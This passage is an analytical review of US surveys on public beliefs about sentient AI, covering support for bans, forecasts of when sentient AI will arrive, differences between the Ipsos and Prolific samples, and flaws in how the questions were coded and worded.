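Support for banning sentient AI had risen by 3.8 points by 2023, but the increase narrowly missed significance after the paper's correction. The team's short summary for a general audience, by Pauketat and colleagues, nevertheless lists support for banning "sentience-related AI technologies" among the significant increases. That phrase may refer to the index of three bans rather than to the single item, but readers could easily miss the difference.

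The trend is much clearer in the next wave, from late 2024, in which Pauketat and colleagues report 66% support, 8.3 points above 2021. If about 15% of respondents had no opinion, as in 2021, the rise is roughly 3.5 standard errors. The 2023 supplement had already found 69.5% support, but it asked the question among items about AI risk. Adding that figure to the series would show support jumping in mid-2023 and then falling.

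### Why the sentience timeline can't show a trend

In its summary, the team describes the public's forecast for sentient AI as "now only in five years", implying that the date had moved closer. The main problem with this claim is a change in how respondents entered their answers.

Survey respondents estimate how many years it will take for AI to become sentient, or enter one of two codes if they don't want to give a number. In 2021, 0 meant "never" and −1 meant "already". Pauketat and colleagues explain in a note that the researchers reversed the codes in 2023, so that 0 meant "already" and −1 meant "never".

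The new version is more natural, since something that has already happened is zero years away. For the same reason, some respondents in 2021 may have typed 0 to mean "already" without reading the instructions closely. The researchers would have counted those answers as "never" and left them out of the median. In 2023 the same answers would have counted as "already" and pulled the median down, so the forecast could look shorter even if nobody had changed their mind.

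There is some sign that this happened. Anthis and colleagues report highly significant changes in the shares who answered "already" and "never". But answers to the direct question of whether any current AI is sentient, which offered "yes", "no" and "not sure", did not change significantly. If many more people had really come to believe in sentient AI, the answers to both questions should have changed.

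The basic numbers also differ between the publications. The 2023 report gives a median of ten years for 2021 and five for 2023, but describes this as a three-year fall that was not statistically significant. The paper gives a 2021 median of five years and reports a significant change in the forecast among people who expected sentient AI in the future (p < 0.001). That group excludes anyone who answered with either code, so the reversal matters less there, although people who misread the codes could still be in the wrong group.

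Some of the confusion may come from switching between the 2023 median that includes the "already" answers, which was five years, and the one that excludes them, which was ten. People also tend to guess in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from ten years to five.

The question about how likely AI is to be sentient within the next 100 years is a better measure because it did not use the reversed codes. The average answer in 2023 was 64.1%, and both publications reported a significant rise since 2021. Americans probably did come to see sentient AI as more likely, but we can't tell from the survey how much sooner they expected it.

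### Does fear of AI reduce concern for it?

Since the first wave, the researchers have suggested that caution about AI may reduce moral concern for it. In the 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues worry that people may one day treat sentient AIs much as they now treat farmed animals, whose capacity to feel is acknowledged but who have little legal protection. If warnings about dangerous AI made that outcome more likely, campaigners for AI safety and for AI welfare would be in conflict.

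The 2021 evidence for such a trade-off is thin. Caution did not correlate with moral consideration of sentient AIs. Pauketat and colleagues found that more cautious people were less likely to forecast that AI welfare would be an important issue in an imagined future full of sentient AIs, or that advocacy for AIs would be necessary. But these are predictions about society, and a person can expect the public to ignore AI welfare while believing it would be wrong to do so.

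The 2023 supplement offers stronger evidence. Pauketat and colleagues found two clusters of attitudes:

- **Risk:** fear of human extinction, caution about AI development and perceived threat.
- **Morality:** seeing minds in language models, concern for how people treat AIs, positive emotions towards AIs and trust in them.

Attitudes within each cluster tended to go together, and the two clusters were negatively correlated. The negative correlation is more impressive given acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement, because it pushes the correlation between any two sets of statements upwards. Acquiescence could also have hidden a weak negative correlation in 2021. Still, Pauketat and colleagues overstate the findings when they write that more caution was associated with less moral consideration in every wave.

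One possible explanation draws on work by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, which Anthis and colleagues discuss. Gray and Wegner argue that people tend to sort others into those who act, for good or ill, and those who are acted upon. Someone who sees AI mainly as a dangerous actor may then find it hard to imagine AI as a victim.

However, a simpler explanation is that how much people like AI in general could produce the negative correlation by itself. The "morality" cluster includes trust, awe and excitement, which have little to do with morality. People who like AI may trust it, enjoy it, see more mind in it and object to mistreating it, while seeing little need for bans, and people who dislike it may answer the other way round. If so, frightening people about AI might have no effect on their moral concern.

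In the supplement, only 23% trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 27% trusted an AI's creators to control its current and future versions, according to Pauketat and colleagues. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 data to study how support for regulation relates to perceived risk and to trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies. Separating these kinds of trust helps because someone who wants a ban out of distrust for the developers may have nothing against the AIs. The study was designed to explain support for regulation, so it doesn't test whether fear lowers moral concern. It also uses answers from a single point in time, which can show that trust and policy views go together but not that one shapes the other.

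Changes over time give the trade-off little support. Between 2021 and 2023, perceived threat rose, and so did concern for the eleven kinds of AI. Scores on the statements about sentient AI fell, as expected under a trade-off, but not significantly. By 2024, support for the ban had risen again while average concern had stayed the same. The 2024 Prolific sample scored lower than the Ipsos sample on both threat and concern.

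Correlations across people can be a bad guide to how public opinion changes over time. In the 2024 analysis by Pauketat and colleagues, people with more exposure to AI tended to feel less threatened by it. From that correlation, one might have expected perceived threat to fall as exposure rose, but reported exposure and perceived threat both rose significantly from 2021 to 2023.

Pauketat and colleagues call for experiments. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read about the dangers of AI and others to read something neutral, then ask both groups how a sentient AI should be treated. Interviewing the same people several times would also show whether those who become more afraid of AI become less concerned about how it is treated. The first three AIMS surveys could not show this because the researchers excluded anyone who had taken part before.

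## How the results compare with other samples and other surveys

AIMS can track opinion only if the researchers recruit respondents in much the same way each time. To test how much this matters, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire in late 2024 to their usual sample from Ipsos and to 1,510 adults from Prolific, an online platform where people take paid studies. Much of the other research on attitudes to digital minds relies on Prolific. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items.

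| Measure, late 2024 | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists (yes / no / not sure) | 17% / 45% / 38% | 11% / 64% / 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible (yes / no / not sure) | 35% / 25% / 40% | 41% / 25% / 34% |
| Supports a ban on sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Average concern for eleven kinds of AI (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Average of the four mind ratings (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
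| Has had a conversation with a robot/AI | 29% | 64% |

(All figures are unweighted except those for the ban.)

With samples this large, a gap of about 4 points on an agree-or-disagree item is enough to be statistically significant, so many of the differences could be small. But some were large compared with the changes over time. The mind ratings differed by 5.0 points between the samples, but rose by only 3.1 points between 2021 and 2023. Support for a ban was 57% on Prolific, almost the same as the 57.7% in the 2021 main survey, so moving the survey to Prolific in 2024 would have hidden the rise in support.

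Prolific respondents were more certain than Ipsos respondents that no AI is sentient yet, but more of them thought that one could be. Ipsos respondents more often said they were not sure about either question.

### Why demographics explain so little

In the Prolific sample, 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% in the Ipsos sample, and 36% were not religious, compared with 22%. Prolific respondents were also somewhat more liberal and had more experience with AI. To see whether such differences produced the gap in attitudes, Pauketat and colleagues used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps.

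The researchers first estimate how strongly each trait, such as age or income, is associated with moral concern. They then multiply each estimate by the difference between the two samples' averages on that trait. The sum of these products is the "explained" part of the gap, which is how large the gap would be if people with the same traits answered alike in both samples. The rest is "unexplained". A trait can contribute much to the explained part only if the samples differ on it and it is related to moral concern.

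The gap in moral concern was 0.43 points, and the measured traits explained 4.3% of it, or

0.043 × 0.43 ≈ 0.02 points.

Exposure to AI worked in the opposite direction. People with more exposure tended to show more concern, so on this trait alone the Prolific sample should have scored about 0.04 points higher than the Ipsos sample. For the mind ratings, the traits together predicted that Prolific respondents would score 2.2 points higher, but they scored 5.0 points lower, so adjusting for demographics widens the gap.

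The income figures look doubtful. Only 6% of the Prolific sample reported $100,000 or more, against 47% of the Ipsos sample, even though more than half of the Prolific sample had a degree. Perhaps some people gave their own income and others their household's. If so, the estimates of income's contribution are unreliable, although that contribution was only 3.4% for moral concern.

The unexplained part covers everything the researchers didn't measure, such as why people joined a panel, how many AI studies they had already taken part in and how carefully they read the questions. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to turn Prolific results into Ipsos results by adjusting for demographics, which seems right.

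### Which sample is nearer the truth?

Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as the standard because it matches the census on more traits, but their own decomposition weakens this argument. If education, income and the other traits account for so little of the gap in moral concern, matching the census on them can't make the Ipsos figure much more accurate. Both samples also consist of people who signed up to take surveys. The comparison shows that at least one sample gives inaccurate estimates of public opinion on many questions, but it doesn't show which one.

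Figures on AI use provide a rough outside check. Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so people can't volunteer. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes growing use of chatbots, and Futurism's *Polls* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 33% of US adults used them in 2024 and 49% in 2026. In the AIMS samples from late 2024, 29% of Ipsos respondents and 64% of Prolific respondents said they had had a conversation with a robot or AI. The questions differ, since a chat with a voice assistant might count as a conversation, but the Ipsos sample still looks much closer to the public in its familiarity with AI. This doesn't settle the question about moral concern, because greater familiarity should have raised the Prolific score.

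Another answer casts some doubt on both samples. Among Ipsos respondents, 15% said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, as did 32% of Prolific respondents. Both figures seem implausibly high for American adults. Some respondents may have counted novels about robots, but others probably said they had read such a book when they hadn't.

### Careless answers and invented names

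Careless answering is a particular problem for rare beliefs. Suppose that 11% of people really think sentient AI exists, as on Prolific. If just 7% of Ipsos respondents ticked "yes" without thinking, the result would be

0.93 × 11% + 7% ≈ 17%,

which is the Ipsos figure. However, people who tick "yes" regardless would also have said that sentient AI is possible, and fewer Ipsos respondents said so. Random clicking doesn't fit well either. About 27% of the sample would have had to click at random to lift "yes" from 11% to 17%, and "not sure" would then have been about 27% too, instead of 38%. Many Ipsos respondents probably just didn't know.

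A habit of agreeing with statements may better explain some of the other gaps. Ipsos respondents scored higher on perceived threat and support for bans, but also on the statements about treating sentient AI well. In the 2023 supplement, fear of AI and concern for it tended to go in opposite directions, so it is odd for one sample to score higher on both. A stronger tendency to agree would produce that pattern, but it wouldn't directly explain the gap in the ratings of eleven kinds of AI, because those questions didn't ask for agreement.

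To detect some false answers in the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues mixed three invented names ("Talos Systems", "Amari" and "singular classifier") with thirteen real companies, systems and technical terms, and asked respondents whether they had heard of each in the context of AI. People who claim to know an invented name may be guessing, confused or inattentive, and their number gives some idea of how many claims about the real names are false.

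The names aren't perfect for this purpose. Shun'ichi Amari is a pioneer of neural network theory, so a well-informed respondent could truthfully say they had heard of "Amari". Talos is a bronze automaton in Greek myth, which might make the company name feel familiar. The researchers also counted "probably yes" as a yes, so vague recognition was enough to count.

Pauketat and colleagues don't use the invented names when they interpret their results, but the names could help test the figures on sentience. Ten percent of the same respondents said they thought ChatGPT was sentient. If leaving out the people who "recognized" the invented names sharply lowered that share, careless answering would be a serious problem. Anyone could check this with the open data.

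### Asking for a probability

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question in a different form in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues and 838 US adults from Prolific. The analysis covers 825 of the adults, because 12 failed an attention check and one left before reaching it. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, but the email didn't mention consciousness, so strong views on the subject probably had little influence on who replied.

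Dreksler and colleagues used "subjective experience" to mean having a first-person point of view on the world, whether through perception or feeling. This is broader than sentience in AIMS. An AI that saw colors but never enjoyed or disliked anything would have subjective experience but not sentience.

About half the respondents estimated the probability that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, would exist by 2034 and would exist by 2100. The public's median answers were 5%, 30% and 60%, and the researchers' were 1%, 25% and 70%. The median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 25% among the public and 10% among researchers.

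The median probability of 5% is compatible with the 17% or 11% who answered "yes" in AIMS later that year, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance would naturally answer "no" or "not sure" to a yes-or-no question. The public's average probability was 16% because a minority gave much higher numbers. Three-quarters gave 25% or less, which is consistent with a "yes" share of 11% on the same platform.

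The forecasts are harder to reconcile. In the 2023 main survey, the median guess was that sentient AI was five years away. Dreksler and colleagues asked the other half of their respondents for the year by which an AI with subjective experience would be 50% likely, and the public's median was 2050. Neither median includes people who think it will never happen, because AIMS left them out and Dreksler and colleagues didn't offer "never" as an answer to this question. The panels may account for some of the difference. It may also be, though this is apparently untested, that people choose a small round number like five or ten when they guess a number of years, but think of 2030 or 2050 when they name a year.

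### Scepticism and surprisingly high concern

The AIMS researchers emphasize that Americans see more mind in AI, and show more moral concern for it, than they expected. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, stresses instead that public scepticism remains high. The two differ in emphasis, but their work is connected. Ali Ladak, who works on AIMS, also ran one of the main studies Caviola cites, and Caviola helped run the survey by Dreksler and colleagues.

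One of Caviola's examples is a 2024 paper by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, who surveyed about 300 US residents on how capable ChatGPT is of conscious experience. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"), a third of participants chose 0 and the median was 16. Caviola argues that these ratings are too low to carry much moral weight, even though the result could be reported as two-thirds of people seeing some consciousness in ChatGPT.

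That depends on what people mean by 16. They could mean a 16% chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or a faint degree of consciousness. If they mean a 16% chance, most people's own standards support Caviola. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67%.

Respondents to the AIMS supplement gave language models an average of 31.9 for having feelings, about twice Colombatto and Fleming's median. But averages are well above medians when most people answer near zero and a few answer near 100, so the gap may reflect little difference in opinion. Ratings also depend on how the scale is labeled. In an experiment by Carter Allen and Caviola, 100 meant a capacity to suffer comparable to a human's, and participants gave an AI model an average of only 9.5. The average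 rose to 15.1 after a game in which participants could earn more money by "harming" the model, which pleaded with them and described its pain if they did. Most participants seem to have taken the pleas as pretense.

Ladak and Caviola tested whether people would see a much more advanced AI as sentient. Participants imagined working in the year 2200 with a colleague called Emma, who seemed entirely human on a video call but turned out to be an AI. They also read that experts unanimously agreed that Emma had real feelings, but 70% of them still attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. Describing Emma as an exact digital replica of a human brain, or giving her a lifelike body, raised her ratings only to about the same level as the ant's.

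This makes answers to the AIMS questions about "sentient robots/AIs" harder to interpret, because respondents were asked to assume sentience. If people doubt Emma's feelings even when experts unanimously agree that she has them, many AIMS respondents probably didn't fully accept that the AIs were sentient either. The 71% who said that sentient AIs deserve respect may therefore include people who were picturing a clever machine without feelings. Concern could be higher if respondents believed that the AI could feel.

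Respondents in AIMS and participants in the Emma study also compared AIs with different things. In the 2023 AIMS survey, exact digital copies of human brains received more moral concern than any other kind of AI, but respondents were comparing them with cleaning robots and video game characters. Participants in the Emma study had a human, a chimpanzee and an ant for comparison, so an AI that ranked first in AIMS could easily rank last there.

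Caviola and the AIMS researchers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. The concern was "surprisingly high" in that it was higher than the researchers had forecast, and much of it was for AI defined as able to feel. Caviola writes mostly about whether people believe that any AI can feel.

The numbers differ in one place. Caviola reports that 44% of participants in the work with Ladak thought AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Caviola calls the 2023 AIMS results comparable, but only 24% of AIMS respondents ruled out sentient AI. The choice of panel doesn't explain the gap, because Ladak and Caviola used Prolific, and 25% of the AIMS sample from Prolific also ruled it out. The wording might explain it, since "feelings" is an everyday word that people have firm opinions about, while "sentient" is unfamiliar enough that some may hesitate to say "never".

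Almost all of this evidence is American. Caviola mentions a 2008 study by Haslam and colleagues in which people in Australia, China and Italy all rated robots near the bottom for emotion, but that study came out long before ChatGPT.

### Comparing the figures

Recent polling on rights is also scarce. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* describes a September 2025 poll of 353 people who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Of these, 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, 34% opposed any legal rights and 20% were not sure.

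About 58% of Verasight respondents with an opinion favored some rights, compared with 37.7% for sentient AIs in the 2023 main AIMS survey. The groups are very different, and people who turn to a chatbot for comfort may well be more sympathetic to AI. The Verasight question also offered "limited" rights as a middle option, while AIMS respondents could only agree or disagree with granting legal rights.

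| Survey and date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, April–May 2023 | 1,169 US adults, Ipsos | Is any existing AI sentient? (yes / no / not sure) | 18.8% yes |
| AIMS supplement, May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults, Ipsos | Is ChatGPT sentient? (yes / no / not sure) | 10% yes |
| AIMS, November–December 2024 | 1,099 US adults, Ipsos | Is any existing AI sentient? (yes / no / not sure) | 17% yes |
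| AIMS, November–December 2024 | 1,510 US adults, Prolific | Is any existing AI sentient? (yes / no / not sure) | 11% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | 368 US adults, Prolific | Probability that an AI has subjective experience now | Median 5%, average 16% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024 | 265 AI researchers | Probability that an AI has subjective experience now | Median 1%, average 12% |
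| Colombatto and Fleming, published 2024 | About 300 US residents | ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience (0–100) | Median 16 |
| Ladak and Caviola, published 2025 | Prolific participants | Could AI ever have feelings? | 25% possible, 31% unsure, 44% never |
| Verasight, September 2025 | 353 US adults who had used AI for emotional support | Should very advanced AIs have legal rights? | 46% some rights, 34% none, 20% unsure |

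The survey date seems to matter least for belief in sentient AI, since the Ipsos figure hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Changing the panel shifted the figure by 6 points. In 2023, belief was about 9 points lower when the question named ChatGPT instead of asking about any AI, although the two questions came from different questionnaires.

Small differences in wording can matter even more for fears about AI. In the 2023 main survey, 58.7% agreed that AI "may be harmful to me personally". According to Futurism, 31% in Pew's 2026 survey expected AI to affect them negatively. Someone who thinks harm is possible but unlikely could agree with the AIMS statement and still not expect a negative effect.

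The largest disagreement over policy is about bans. Dreksler and colleagues found no majority for one: 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. In the AIMS sample from Ipsos, 66% supported a global ban on sentient AI. Using Prolific accounts for about 9 points of the difference, because support in the AIMS sample from Prolific was 57%. The answer scale accounts for some more. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, which AIMS does not, and AIMS also leaves out people with no opinion. Counting only those who took a side, support in their survey was

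31 / (31 + 41) ≈ 43%.

That still leaves a gap of 14 points between two Prolific samples, which the wording of the questions may help explain. The public was more willing to restrain developers than to call for a law. When asked whether developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed, so 57% of those who took a side agreed. The AIMS statement doesn't mention who would impose the ban, so some respondents may have agreed with it just because they think nobody should build sentient AI.
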